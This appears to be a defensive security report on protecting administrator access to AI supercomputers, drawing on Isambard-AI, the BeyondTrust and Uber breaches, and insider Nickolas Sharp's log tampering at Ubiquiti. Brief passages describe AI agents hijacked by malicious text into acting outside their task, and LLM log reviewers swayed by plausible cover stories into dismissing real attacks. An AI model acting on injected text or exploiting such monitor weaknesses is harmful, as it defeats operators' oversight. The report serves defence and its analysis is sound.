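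Isambard-AI has something similar for Jupyter, a tool for writing and running code in a browser. The browser connects to the access zone, the identity broker confirms who the user is, and a pair of relay programs called Zenith carries the connection to the user's notebook. The VPN for administrators is between a bastion and an identity-aware proxy. It puts their computers on a private network, as older VPNs do, but their roles determine what they can reach.

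This approach is an example of zero trust, the principle that being on an internal network is no reason to trust a connection. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on AI agents in supercomputing, points out that these checks have a limit, because an agent can pass every one at login and still act outside its task if malicious text has hijacked it. The same is true of an administrator whose laptop has been hijacked.

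A device check asks whether the connecting computer belongs to the organization and is in good order, for example with current software and an encrypted disk. How much this adds depends on what the attacker controls:

- An attacker who tricks an administrator into typing a password on a fake login page gets little from it if the account also needs a YubiKey, because the key won't answer a fake page. A device check adds a second barrier.
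- An attacker who steals the token that a browser keeps after login can often skip the password and the YubiKey. A device check stops this attack if the proxy repeats it for each connection and the laptop proves its identity with a key locked in its security chip.
- An attacker who runs malware on the administrator's own laptop connects from an approved device. The check may notice outdated software or a disabled virus scanner, but malware with full control of the laptop can falsify the report.

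None of these checks hinders a malicious administrator.

The Isambard Team guide mentions no device check for admin accounts. It tells new staff to apply for the right to raise their own privileges on their work laptops so they can install Homebrew, a package manager. Engineers often need this right, but it gives malware a better chance of taking full control of the laptop.

Staff can also register another YubiKey themselves once they have logged in. Unless AWS requires the existing key first, malware controlling a logged-in browser might use the same page to register the attacker's key, much like adding a key to a server's authorized list.

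### Does one entrance make the cluster safer?

With a single entrance, the operator has fewer exposed machines to patch and can see in one place who connects. Williams and Alam planned to send logs from all systems to an off-site security center, which would feed the university's own monitoring and a "kill switch" for the network. These measures help defend against an outsider who has no credential or a stolen one.

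Williams and Alam listed overload of a shared access point, such as the SSH bastion, among the system's vulnerabilities, and noted that either an attack or legitimate traffic could cause it. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Archived issues* records two access problems. Clifton sometimes failed to obtain a certificate, and in August 2025 users could not reach the smaller, older part of Isambard-AI. The centre gave no cause for the second problem, so the gateway may not have been involved.

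Administrators depend on AWS's identity service and Tailscale, so an outage at either could lock them out while the cluster itself was running normally. BriCS has not published an emergency access route. *What Isambard has learned from the cloud* (Williams, 2025) describes using the cloud as a security boundary, with all user authentication off-site. BriCS manages its cloud resources separately from its on-site machines. It runs some management services on-site because the cloud versions respond too slowly. Having them on-site should also help if the internet connection fails.

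A bastion protects only the connections that pass through it, and a modern cluster has several other ways in. One is the baseboard management controller in each server. If login or compute nodes can reach the controllers' network, a researcher's stolen account may be enough to start attacking the controllers. Cloud consoles are another. BriCS keeps its administrators' identities in AWS, so someone with enough rights in that AWS account could create a new administrator, or reset an existing one's login, and then connect through the bastion as that administrator. Tailscale's control panel needs similar protection because it controls who can join the private network.

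Kubernetes adds another route to the nodes. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, tested it on a group of Isambard-AI nodes, partly to host AI models for AISI and other users. An authorized person can use the Kubernetes programming interface to run programs on the nodes without logging in to them. A default network setting blocked access to this interface from outside the nodes, so the team changed the setting. An SSH bastion does not check requests to the interface, so the operator has to secure it separately.

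The trial also exposed a risk from users already inside the cluster. Programs that needed the cluster's fast network ran in a "privileged" section of Kubernetes, which places few limits on them. Watson and colleagues call this "a broad attack surface" and suggest tighter controls. A researcher who could submit such a program might become root on the node and reach another group's model weights there, without using the administrators' access route.

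Watson and colleagues report a security test for a different danger. They gave one container the network identifiers of another and tried to listen in on its traffic. The attempt failed, which is good evidence that the network keeps tenants apart, but the test did not examine the bastion, the VPN or the privileged section.

BriCS doesn't appear to have published a penetration test of either entrance. *Isambard-AI* recommended regular testing, and Williams and Alam listed it as work in progress in April 2024. There are also no public figures for the entrances' login times, failed logins or uptime. Outsiders can at least examine part of the design, because BriCS has released the code of Clifton and Conch. Other organizations already reuse its open-source tools, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*.

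An operator can search for routes around the bastion by trying to reach every controller, API and management console from the internet, from a login node and from inside an ordinary job. Firewalls can then block the paths that nobody needs. A cloud console has to stay reachable, so it needs login checks at least as strict as the bastion's. Very few people should be able to create administrator accounts there.

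## BeyondTrust: when the privileged-access product is the way in

The Isambard-AI team assembled its own access system, but many organizations buy one. BeyondTrust, an American company, sells two such products. Remote Support lets technicians see and control other people's computers from a distance, and Privileged Remote Access gives administrators and outside contractors controlled access to servers. In 2024, attackers stole a key from BeyondTrust and used it to enter computers at the US Treasury. In 2026, attackers exploited flaws in the products themselves. The reported victims were mostly government offices and ordinary companies, but an operator who installs such a product on an AI cluster gives it the same kind of access.

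### What a privileged-access product does

Most of these products include a credential vault, an encrypted store of the passwords and private keys for an organization's machines. The hosted version of Remote Support has one, according to a security guide by BeyondTrust (2024). With a vault, an administrator can work as root without ever learning the root password. A typical session goes like this:

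1. The administrator signs in to the product, normally with a second factor, and chooses a machine.
2. The product checks whether the administrator's role permits the connection. It may also ask a colleague to approve.
3. The product takes the machine's credential out of the vault and logs in on the administrator's behalf.
4. It relays the commands or the screen, and often records them.
5. Afterward it may change the machine's password, so that a copy that leaked during the session stops working.

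This arrangement hinders an attacker who has taken over an administrator's laptop, because the laptop holds no root password to copy. The operator can also cut off an administrator by disabling a single account. Approval and recording hinder a malicious administrator, unless that person runs the product, because whoever manages the vault can usually grant themselves access to any machine in it.

The weakness comes from the same abilities. A vault has to recover the original passwords to use them, so it can't store them only as hashes, the hard-to-reverse scrambled values that websites can use to check passwords. The running product must be able to decrypt its contents, and an attacker who controls it can usually do the same. Firewalls also have to let the product connect to every machine it manages, so an attacker who breaks in gets both working credentials and a network path to the machines.

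These products are often easy for strangers to find. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability in Beyond Trust Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access products* notes that customers typically expose them to the internet so that technicians and contractors can connect from outside. In hospitals, outside suppliers and IT staff use BeyondTrust's software to manage medical devices, patient records and internal servers, according to *H-ISAC TLP White Vulnerability Bulletin BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws* (2026) from Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector. Health-ISAC warns that an attacker who got past the login could move through a hospital's network undetected.

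### The stolen key of 2024

The breach began with a previously unknown flaw in another company's application, which BeyondTrust has not named. According to the findings of BeyondTrust's investigation, quoted in The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025), attackers used the flaw to reach a system in one of its AWS accounts. There they obtained an infrastructure API key, a secret that lets one program send commands to another. The key worked in a second AWS account, where BeyondTrust hosted Remote Support for some customers. The attackers used the key to reset passwords for local accounts, which exist only inside the product, and got into the systems of 17 customers.

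BeyondTrust ran its customers' service in a separate cloud account, much as Netflix advised for its certificate authority. The separation failed because a key accessible from another account gave access to the service's account.

The attackers did not need to compromise an administrator at any of the 17 customers. Even if a customer had given every technician a hardware key and checked every laptop, the attackers could still have set a new password on a local account. Turning off local accounts might have prevented this, unless the attackers could also have used the stolen API key to turn them back on.

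BeyondTrust noticed odd behavior on one customer's system on December 2, 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Three days later it established that several customers were affected, revoked the key and suspended their systems. According to the company's advisory, quoted in CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software*, BeyondTrust notified the affected customers it knew of that day. But the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) told the Senate that it heard from BeyondTrust on December 8. BeyondTrust may not have identified the Treasury as a victim by December 5.

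The attackers had probably been inside for much longer. The Treasury intrusion lasted from about September to December, according to The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more*.

During its investigation, BeyondTrust also found two flaws in its own products, one of them critical. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links the critical flaw to the attack on the Treasury, whereas BeyondTrust's account centers on the stolen key. BeyondTrust had not specifically explained the role of the two flaws when Cybersecurity Dive covered its findings. It is therefore still unclear whether better code in the product would have prevented the breach.

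In its letter to the Senate, the Treasury said only that the attackers had reached some workstations and unclassified documents. *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (Bleiberg and Tarabay, 2025), citing an internal Treasury report, adds that they got into more than 400 laptops and desktops, including that of Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen. They accessed over 3,000 files, employees' usernames and passwords, and material from national security reviews of foreign investments. They did not reach the department's email or classified systems, and they worked outside office hours to avoid notice.

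The Treasury blamed hackers sponsored by the Chinese state, and investigators identified them as Silk Typhoon. In January 2025 the department sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker whom it tied to China's Ministry of State Security (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025). In March the Justice Department unsealed charges against Yin. Prosecutors said that Yin and others had set up an account that controlled the servers used in the intrusion, The Record reported. China's foreign ministry called the accusation against its government "unwarranted and groundless."

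### The flaws of 2026

In early 2026, AI agents built by the security company Hacktron found a new flaw, CVE-2026-1731, in Remote Support and older versions of Privileged Remote Access. Jaiswal and Pedhapati explain in *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust* that the agents were looking for variants of known flaws in business software. The flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity and let an attacker run commands on the product without logging in. According to Unit 42, this amounted to control over the product's configuration, its network traffic and the sessions it was managing.

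The timeline below draws on a BeyondTrust notice (2026), Help Net Security's *Hackers probe, exploit newly patched BeyondTrust RCE flaw (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Attacks*. The first date comes from *CISA Flags BeyondTrust RCE as Used in Ransomware Attacks* by the news aggregator Particle.news.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 31 | Earliest suspicious activity that BeyondTrust later acknowledged |
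| February 2 | All customers hosted by BeyondTrust have the patch |
| February 6 | BeyondTrust discloses the flaw |
| February 10 | Researchers publish working exploit code |
| February 11 | Scanning for the product surges across the internet, and attacks have begun by about this date |
| February 13 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| February 16 | Deadline for US federal agencies to fix it |

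Customers who ran the software themselves and had not turned on automatic updates therefore had about five days between the disclosure and the first wave of attacks. If the activity on January 31 was an attack, at least one intruder acted before both the patch and the disclosure.

Jaiswal and Pedhapati found about 11,000 copies of Remote Support exposed to the internet, roughly 8,500 of them self-hosted. Unit 42 later counted more than 16,400 vulnerable systems. The two counts probably came from different search methods, so the higher figure doesn't mean that exposure was growing. Unit 42 saw intruders create administrator accounts, install backdoors and steal data at organizations in five countries, in fields including finance, health care and high technology. CISA later said that ransomware gangs had used the flaw.

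SecurityBrief Asia reported that the security firm Arctic Wolf had observed attacks only on self-hosted systems. In 2024, by contrast, attackers used the stolen key to get into systems that BeyondTrust hosted.

Trey Ford, the security chief of Bugcrowd, told Candid.Technology that customers who run the software themselves have to do their own patching and monitoring and are "operating on an island." That argument for vendor hosting is persuasive for a hospital with a small IT team. It is less persuasive for a company with secret model weights, because a hosted product puts a route to the cluster in the vendor's cloud account, where the company can't inspect or guard it. Self-hosting on a closed network avoids that problem, but the company then needs someone ready to install a patch within hours.

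In July, BeyondTrust warned of two more flaws that let attackers bypass the login under certain settings, and nearly 2,000 copies of the software were still exposed online, according to SC Media's *BeyondTrust warns of critical flaws in remote access software* (2026).

The case disclosed in October looks more serious. BleepingComputer's *BeyondTrust patches zero-day exploited in attacks since August* (2026) reports that on October 15, BeyondTrust told customers to patch a critical flaw in Remote Support that attackers had been exploiting since late August. For about seven weeks, even customers who installed every update on the day it came out were vulnerable. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (2026) describes how a group that Google calls Armory Castle used such flaws to gain lasting, stealthy access. The group is Chinese and deleted logs and other traces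 of its work, according to Arghire's *Chinese APT Exploited BeyondTrust Vulnerability as Zero-Day* (2026). An operator whose only access logs were on the product would have had little left to investigate.

### Uber: the vault's own password

An intruder broke into Uber in September 2022 without needing a flaw in any product. Uber said the intruder had probably bought a contractor's password from criminals who had infected the contractor's personal device with malware. The intruder then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and after refusing at first, the contractor eventually accepted one.

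That gave the intruder an ordinary contractor's access. According to what the intruder told security researchers, a script in a shared folder on Uber's internal network contained the username and password of an administrator of Uber's credential vault. The intruder then obtained secrets from the vault for other systems, including AWS and the company's login services. Uber's public account did not mention the vault, but it confirmed that the intruder had obtained elevated permissions in several internal tools and that Uber had responded by replacing the keys to many internal services.

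If the intruder's story is right, one password in a text file was enough to defeat the vault. Someone had probably put it there so that an automated job could fetch secrets, and people leave private SSH keys unencrypted on servers for the same reason. A safer design gives the job its own credential, limited to the secrets it needs, and requires a hardware key from every person who manages the vault. A YubiKey would also have stopped the barrage of login requests, because approving a login requires touching the key at the computer that is logging in.

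### Controls that would have helped

An operator can place the product behind a VPN or an identity-aware proxy so that strangers on the internet can't send it anything. Unit 42 recommends this over relying on patches alone. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) advised customers who could not patch immediately to restrict who could connect or to take the product off the internet. Either step would have stopped most of the February attackers, because they would first have needed another way into the network.

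Some companies hide the product by moving it to an unusual network port, but this is a poor substitute for closing it off from the internet. The monitoring firm GreyNoise found that most of the February scanning went to such ports, according to Help Net Security. Closing off internet access would not have helped Uber, whose intruder was already inside, or the 17 customers attacked through the vendor in 2024.

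Those customers needed a limit on what the product itself could do. In many access systems, the same software receives a request, notes that a colleague approved it and produces the credential. An attacker who controls that software can skip straight to the last step. An operator can split the work between two services:

- The approval service collects the request and shows it to a second person. That person signs the exact terms (who, which machine and for how long) with a key on their own hardware token.
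- The signing service holds the certificate authority's key and does nothing else. It checks the approver's signature against its own list of approvers before it issues a certificate.

An attacker who takes over the approval service can then invent requests but can't sign them. The attacker could still show the approver a harmless request while submitting a different one for signature, so approvers need to see what they are signing on a device the approval service doesn't control. With the key stolen from BeyondTrust, an attacker could both make a request and authorize it, and so could create working passwords at 17 organizations without approval from anyone there.

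Splitting the services still leaves the signing key as a single point of failure. To guard against its theft, each machine can require a second signature from a key that the access product does not hold. A standard SSH certificate carries only one CA's signature, so the operator has to install a program on each machine to check the second. OpenPubkey, the protocol used by the OPKSSH login tool, has an optional "cosigner" for a similar purpose. This second service confirms the user's identity independently, so taking over the identity provider is not enough to impersonate a user.

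A second signature, made with a key held by the Treasury, is probably the control that would have made the most difference in 2024. Anyone who controlled the Remote Support service could get into the Treasury's workstations. If the workstations had also required this signature, the attackers would have had to break into the Treasury as well. But the check has to run outside the vendor's software, because remote-access programs often have full control of the machine and accept updates from the central service. An attacker who controls the service might send an update that removes the check.

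Fast revocation limits the damage when other defences fail. BeyondTrust revoked the key three days after the first anomaly, but a thief may need only minutes to copy a large model's weights. To revoke a key in minutes, an operator must know in advance what the key can do and what will break without it, and must be willing to act on suspicion. A false alarm cuts off administrators' normal access, so the emergency route must not run through the same product.

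Revoking one key also does not remove an intruder. Someone who has controlled a vault may have copied everything in it, so the operator has to change every password and key inside. The accounts and backdoors that Unit 42 found in February would have survived the patch, which is why Help Net Security told customers who had been slow to install it to assume that attackers had already broken in.

### Are scattered credentials any safer?

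Defenders of central products can fairly reply that an organization without one still has administrator credentials, but they sit on laptops, in scripts and in forgotten files, and thieves take them from there. Unit 42 investigated break-ins from 2023 in which attackers exploited a flaw in SugarCRM, a program for managing customer records, and found long-term AWS keys stored on the servers that ran it. They used the keys to spread into the victims' cloud accounts. Ylonen and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of SSH keys at large enterprises, which also supports this argument. The Uber breach partly supports it too, because a stray password led the attacker to the vault, although the vault then made the breach worse.

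However, there is evidence that a breach of a central product reaches further and that capable attackers keep returning to such a product. A single stolen key exposed 17 organizations. Attackers found usable flaws in BeyondTrust's products in 2024 and twice in 2026. BleepingComputer's October story lists UNC5221 among its keywords. Investigators had also given that name to the Treasury's attackers, but a keyword is weak evidence that the same people were responsible.

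Neither set of cases shows how often similar organizations suffer a breach with and without such a product, which is what a fair comparison of the two approaches would require. Reported incidents can't provide those rates, because a flaw in a commercial product gets a CVE number, a patch and a government alert, while a company that loses one SSH key may never notice.

Whether a central product is safer than keys on laptops depends on how likely each is to be compromised. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 administrators each keep a root key on a laptop, and each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one key is stolen is about 64%. A central product with a 5% yearly chance of a breach would be much safer, even though its breach exposes every machine. For an AI company, the 5% is the more doubtful figure, because a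 government that wants the weights may put far more effort into breaching the product than criminals put into attacking an average customer.

The calculation also treats all successful thefts as equally bad. That is nearly true for model weights, since a thief who can read the shared checkpoints from one machine gains little by entering a thousand others. The usual objection to central products, that one breach opens everything, is therefore weaker for weight theft than for theft from a company whose servers each hold different secrets. It still applies to sabotage, where an attacker who reaches every machine at once can do much more harm.

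An operator can use a commercial product on a closed network for most of a cluster's routine administration, but keep it away from the few storage servers and nodes that hold the most valuable weights. The product's vault would hold no credentials for those machines, and the firewall would block it from reaching them. Access to them can instead require a certificate from a separate authority and a second signature. The extra work is bearable because few people need that access.

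## Ubiquiti: session recording and logs against a malicious administrator

Unlike the attackers in the BeyondTrust and Uber cases, Nickolas Sharp already had access. He was a cloud administrator at Ubiquiti, which makes wireless networking equipment. In December 2020 he copied gigabytes of the company's confidential data, then demanded a ransom while posing as an outside hacker. Short-lived certificates and hardware keys would not have kept him out, because he was entitled to log in. Ubiquiti had to rely on records of what he did, and he tried to erase some of them.

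### The theft and the cover-up

Prosecutors called the employer only "Company-1," as SecurityWeek noted, but The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* identified it. Sharp's job included securing the company's cloud infrastructure. He had administrator rights in its AWS accounts and the highest level of access to its account on GitHub, a service that stores code. SecureWorld (2021) quotes the indictment's approximate timeline:

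| Date in 2020 | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 10 | 2:55 and 3:16 a.m. | Sharp uses his company credentials to open a key that gives access to other AWS credentials |
| December 10 | 3:18 a.m. | Someone uses the same key through Surfshark, a commercial VPN that hides the user's address |
| December 21 | 9:58 p.m. | Sharp logs in to GitHub |
| December 21 | 9:59 p.m. | Someone starts copying the company's code through the VPN |
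| December 22 | 2:16 a.m. | The copying stops, and at about the same time Sharp's home internet fails |
| December 22 | 2:55 a.m. | A minute after the internet returns, the copying resumes from Sharp's home address, without the VPN |
| December 22 | 3:04 to 5:31 a.m. | Sharp copies about 155 code repositories, again through the VPN |

Sharp then set certain AWS logs to be deleted after one day. He also changed the names of session files to make coworkers look responsible, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. In January 2021, while working on the team repairing the damage, he sent Ubiquiti an anonymous demand for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. The company refused, and he published some of the files.

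The FBI searched Sharp's home on March 24. Days later, he posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that an unknown hacker had gained root access to Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. The company's shares fell about 20% after the stories appeared, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value.

In February 2023, Sharp pleaded guilty to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. The judge rejected his claim that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill," according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023). That May, the judge sentenced him to six years in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

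### How investigators identified Sharp

Ubiquiti's investigators had to work out whether the administrator was malicious or compromised. An outsider with Sharp's stolen credentials could have left many of the same log entries, so the use of his account was weak evidence against him by itself.

The connection from his home address was much stronger evidence. Investigators also found that someone had bought the Surfshark subscription through Sharp's PayPal account in July 2020, about six months before the theft. When the FBI confronted him with this, Sharp said someone else must have used the account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*.

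Sharp could shorten how long AWS logs were kept, but he had no control over PayPal's purchase records or his internet provider's record of the outage. His home IP address appeared in a record of connections to GitHub, which he apparently could not erase either. Enough of Ubiquiti's AWS logs also survived to show that he opened the key two minutes before the supposed hacker used it. Investigators were also lucky, because without the outage they would have had only the suspicious timing and the VPN purchase.

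A similar case suggests that attacks on logs are not rare. The U.S. Secret Service (2023) describes a cloud engineer named Brody, whom a San Francisco bank fired in March 2020. According to the indictment, Brody kept a company laptop and used it to delete the bank's code, run a script that deleted logs, and open sessions in colleagues' names.

### Where to record a session

An operator can record administrators' work at several points. The simplest is the terminal, the text window in which they type commands. The recorder saves each piece of text sent to the screen, with the time, so that a reviewer can replay the session, much as with the shell transcripts that Google keeps.

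A terminating gateway, which decrypts each session, can make the same recording, so the machine being repaired doesn't need its own recorder. Okta's *Session recording* describes a gateway that records SSH sessions and Remote Desktop sessions, in which the administrator sees the other computer's whole screen. The gateway includes the time and the user's account in each file's name.

A third place to record is the kernel, the operating system's central program. Other programs must go through the kernel to start a program, open a file or make a network connection, so a recorder there can list actions that never appear on the screen. Teleport, which sells access software, offers this kind of recording as an option alongside its terminal recordings.

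Cloud providers also keep a record of API calls, the requests through which people and programs control cloud services. AWS's version is called CloudTrail.

| Point of capture | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Commands and the output the administrator saw | What a script does without displaying it, and work done without a terminal |
| Gateway | The same, for every session through the gateway | Connections by another route, and programs that keep running after the session |
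| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | What was on the screen, and why the administrator did it |
| Cloud provider | Who made each API call, when, and from which address | Anything done inside a machine, and sometimes reads of individual files |

The last gap matters for model weights because CloudTrail, by default, records changes to a storage service but not each download from it. An operator who keeps checkpoints there has to turn on the more detailed log to record downloads.

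A recorder on a bastion would probably have missed Sharp's main theft, because he copied the code straight from GitHub to his own computer. It would also miss an administrator who downloads a checkpoint through a storage API, because that doesn't involve opening a terminal on the cluster. Operators therefore need to compare data access logs with session recordings and job approvals. If a file server's log shows a large read by an administrator's account, the reviewer should be able to find the repair session or approved job that explains it.

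### What makes a record trustworthy

Sharp's change to the retention setting effectively deleted the logs after a day. He could make it because the same administrator rights covered both Ubiquiti's systems and the logs of what people did on them. It is safer to send the logs to a separate account owned by another team, where the administrators' systems can add records but can't change or remove them. Write-once storage also prevents anyone, even the account's owner, from deleting a file before a set date.

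The other team should also receive an alert whenever someone changes a retention setting or turns off a recorder. There are few good reasons to do either during an incident.

Arent (2025) says in *AI Session Recording Summaries for SSH, Kubernetes Exec, and Postgres* that Teleport can encrypt recordings before uploading them. This stops a thief from reading them in storage, but it doesn't stop anyone with delete permission from erasing them.

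Records should also leave the machine quickly. Okta's gateway holds a session's files until the session ends and can only then upload them to outside storage. During a three-hour repair, the record of the first commands stays on the gateway for about three hours, where someone who controls the gateway could alter it. Facebook's servers sent their logs to a central system in real time, which left much less time for tampering.

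Sequence checks can reveal tampering that the other measures failed to prevent. The recorder numbers every entry and adds a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous hash. If someone changes entry 412, its hash and all later ones no longer match. If someone deletes it, the numbers skip from 411 to 413.

An attacker who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. To make this detectable, the recorder can send its newest hash to another team's system every minute. Rewriting any entry more than a minute old would then create a mismatch. The recorder can also send a regular "still recording" message, whose absence would show that the log has stopped even though there is no gap in the entry numbers.

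Session records should take the user's identity from the login system, not from text the user can edit. Sharp renamed session files, and a reviewer who trusted the names would have suspected innocent colleagues. The Justice Department does not explain what kind of session files they were. AWS describes a Teleport setup that attaches the user's identity to each event as it is captured.

Finally, a company must restrict who sees the evidence in an investigation. Sharp was on Ubiquiti's response team, where he could presumably learn what his colleagues had found. Few companies can exclude every administrator, because they need people who know the systems, but a company can exclude those whose accounts appear in the suspicious records.

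### How much can people review?

Suppose a cluster's administrators hold 200 recorded sessions a week, each 40 minutes long. That produces about 133 hours of recordings. If a reviewer can watch attentively for 30 hours a week, reviewing all of them takes between four and five people. Playing the recordings at double speed would halve that, though reviewers would probably miss more. The load is far bigger at large companies, where thousands of engineers can easily produce more than 5,000 hours of recordings a month, according to Arent.

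The table compares full review with two cheaper methods. The figures for automated triage are based on the assumption that software flags 99% of malicious sessions and 2% of innocent ones. These rates are close to the best published test results.

| Method | Sessions watched each week | Hours each week | Chance that a person watches a given malicious session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 200 | 133 | 100% |
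| Random sample of 5% | 10 | 6.7 | 5% |
| Automated triage | About 4 | 2.7 | 99% |

Random sampling works better against someone who misbehaves repeatedly. After five malicious sessions, the chance that a reviewer has watched at least one is about 23%. Sampling is a poor defense against weight theft, which may take only one session. An operator can improve the odds of catching a theft by reviewing every session on the machines that hold the weights and sampling the rest.

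Triage looks best by far, but nearly all its alarms would be false. If one session a year is malicious, the software will flag it along with about 208 innocent ones. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one.

### Language models as reviewers

The assumed error rates come from *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system in which several language models can vote on whether a log entry is malicious. On two versions of a public data set of simulated employee activity, the system caught about 99% of the malicious entries and wrongly flagged about 2% of the innocent ones. The data covered logins, email, file access and web visits, so the results may not carry over to recordings of root sessions.

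The false alarm rate also varied widely with the model and the version of the data. With the same prompt, one model flagged 1.9% of innocent entries in the newer version and 16.3% in the older one, which would mean about four and 33 false alarms a week in the example above. A Llama model flagged more than 60% in both versions.

Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, uses the system in its security center. Li and colleagues estimate from past logs that it cuts the number of entries staff must analyze by about 90%. That reduction alone isn't evidence that the system catches attacks, and they don't report how many real threats it missed there.

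Test sets also contain far more attacks than real logs do. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a system in which a language model lists warning signs in a user's activity, and a second step then judges the sequence. It beat an earlier system that had caught every attack but raised too many false alarms for practical use. However, 46% of the samples in one test were malicious, and the paper acknowledges that its precision scores do not reflect the rate of attacks in the full data.

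The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the software judges single commands or whole sessions. *SENTINEL* (2026) examines single Windows commands, and it caught 81.8% of malicious ones while wrongly flagging one innocent command in 1,000. If a session contains 100 commands and the errors are independent, 9.5% of innocent sessions will contain at least one false alarm, or 19 sessions a week in the example. SENTINEL's separate detector for unusual commands flagged about 5% of innocent ones, which would put an alarm in almost every session. AI clusters mostly run Linux, for which there is no comparable labeled test set.

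The most relevant results for a large cluster are less encouraging. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) considers how to defend a hyperscale provider's production systems, including accelerators, where innocent activity such as routine administrator sessions can look like an attack. A language model filtered out false alarms well, but it dismissed a third of the real attacks it reviewed, and a plausible cover story could change its decision. Further training a small model with reinforcement learning made it dismiss more attacks of unfamiliar types. The paper recommends using a language model only at the end of the process, with fixed rules that limit what it may dismiss.

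Commercial products already summarize recordings in this way. Teleport launched its version in September 2025. After a session ends, the software sends the recording to a language model, which summarizes it and rates the risk from low to critical. The summary usually appears within a minute of the upload, and the operator can forward the rating to its alarm system. Teleport (2025) says customers cut their review time by 90%, but Teleport's *Session Recording Summaries* warns that accuracy may vary and gives no error rates. Infisical's *AI Session Insights*, the guide to a competing product, tells customers to treat the summaries as a starting point.

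An operator should use such a rating to decide which sessions people watch first, but should not close a case involving the weights just because the rating is low. A person should review any session the model can't process, such as one that is too long. Planting a few staged thefts among the recordings each month would show how many the reviewers and the software miss.

### Deterrence, detection and proof

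Recording is best supported as a way to prove afterward what someone did. The logs and connection records helped convict Sharp even though he had tampered with some of them. But this is a case where the logs worked, and a thief whom they failed to identify would not appear in a court case.

The evidence that monitoring can detect malicious administrators comes mainly from simulated data. At Ubiquiti, Sharp accessed the key on December 10 and finished copying on December 22, and the company told customers about the breach on January 11. Public accounts do not explain what first alerted the company. Sharp copied 155 repositories in under two and a half hours, about one a minute, so a simple alarm on the rate of copying might have caught him that night.

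Even quick detection may come too late to protect model weights, because a thief can copy them in minutes and Teleport's review starts only after the session ends. An automatic limit on outgoing data could interrupt the copying. Requiring a second person to approve access beforehand, as the NSA did after the Snowden leaks, could prevent the copying from starting.

There is very little evidence on whether recording deters malicious administrators. Sharp helped run the systems that kept the logs, so he must have known about them, and he responded by hiding his IP address and shortening how long the logs were kept. Recording may have discouraged other people, but they would not appear in court records. Malicious administrators are also so rare that one company could hardly measure the effect by comparing teams with and without recording.

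### Secrets in recordings and the privacy of staff

An administrator's screen may show passwords, access tokens or customers' data, and a recording keeps them long after the session. Citrix's *AI-powered insights for session recording* describes a tool that searches recorded screens for sensitive information, which suggests that such information often appears there. A recording can capture a token that gives access to checkpoint storage, though the weights themselves are too large to capture this way. An archive of root sessions therefore needs nearly as much protection as a credential vault. Operators can also have the recorder mask known secrets, and they can replace any credential that appears in a recording.

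Sending recordings to an outside company's language model creates another copy of those secrets. Teleport leaves the feature off by default and lets customers connect a model they run themselves. Li and colleagues focused on open models running inside Xiaohongshu's network for the same reason. An AI developer can easily use its own models for this.

Recordings also show how employees work, minute by minute, including their mistakes and sometimes their private messages. Arent suggests using them to coach staff, which may help but goes beyond the security purpose that justified the recording. Administrators who expect their managers to study every typing error have a reason to resent the system. An operator can reduce the intrusion by telling staff what it records, recording only privileged sessions, and logging who watches the recordings. Teleport's standard access role lets users see only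 their own sessions, while an auditor can see everyone's.

Deleting recordings early protects privacy and secrets, but it can destroy evidence. The FBI searched Sharp's home three months after the theft, and prosecutors announced the charges almost a year after it. An operator could keep full recordings for a few months, keep the much smaller logs of commands and connections for several years, and suspend all deletion during an investigation.

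## OpenAI: temporary grants on research clusters

Nickolas Sharp could access a key to Ubiquiti's cloud accounts at three in the morning because his administrator rights were always active. In June 2024, OpenAI described how it limited this kind of standing access on the supercomputers that trained its models. Staff who needed a sensitive resource, such as the storage for unreleased model weights, had to request access, which expired after a set time. OpenAI has since rebuilt parts of its research infrastructure, so the current system may differ.

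### AccessManager

The research clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Kubernetes managed their programs. Azure's identity service, Entra ID, verified who was logging in and looked for unusual logins. AccessManager, a service OpenAI built, then controlled what each person could do.

AccessManager sent each request to approvers set by the resource's policy. OpenAI could make a policy strict or flexible, and it required multi-party approval for storage that held model weights. Access to sensitive resources expired unless the holder renewed it.

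OpenAI also connected GPT-4, then its leading model, to AccessManager to help people request narrower access. Permissions are grouped into roles, and a large company may have hundreds. An administrator who wants to read one storage server's error log may not know that a role exists for that, and may request a general storage role that also gives access to model checkpoints. With AccessManager, the administrator could search for the server, and GPT-4 would suggest roles that gave access to it.

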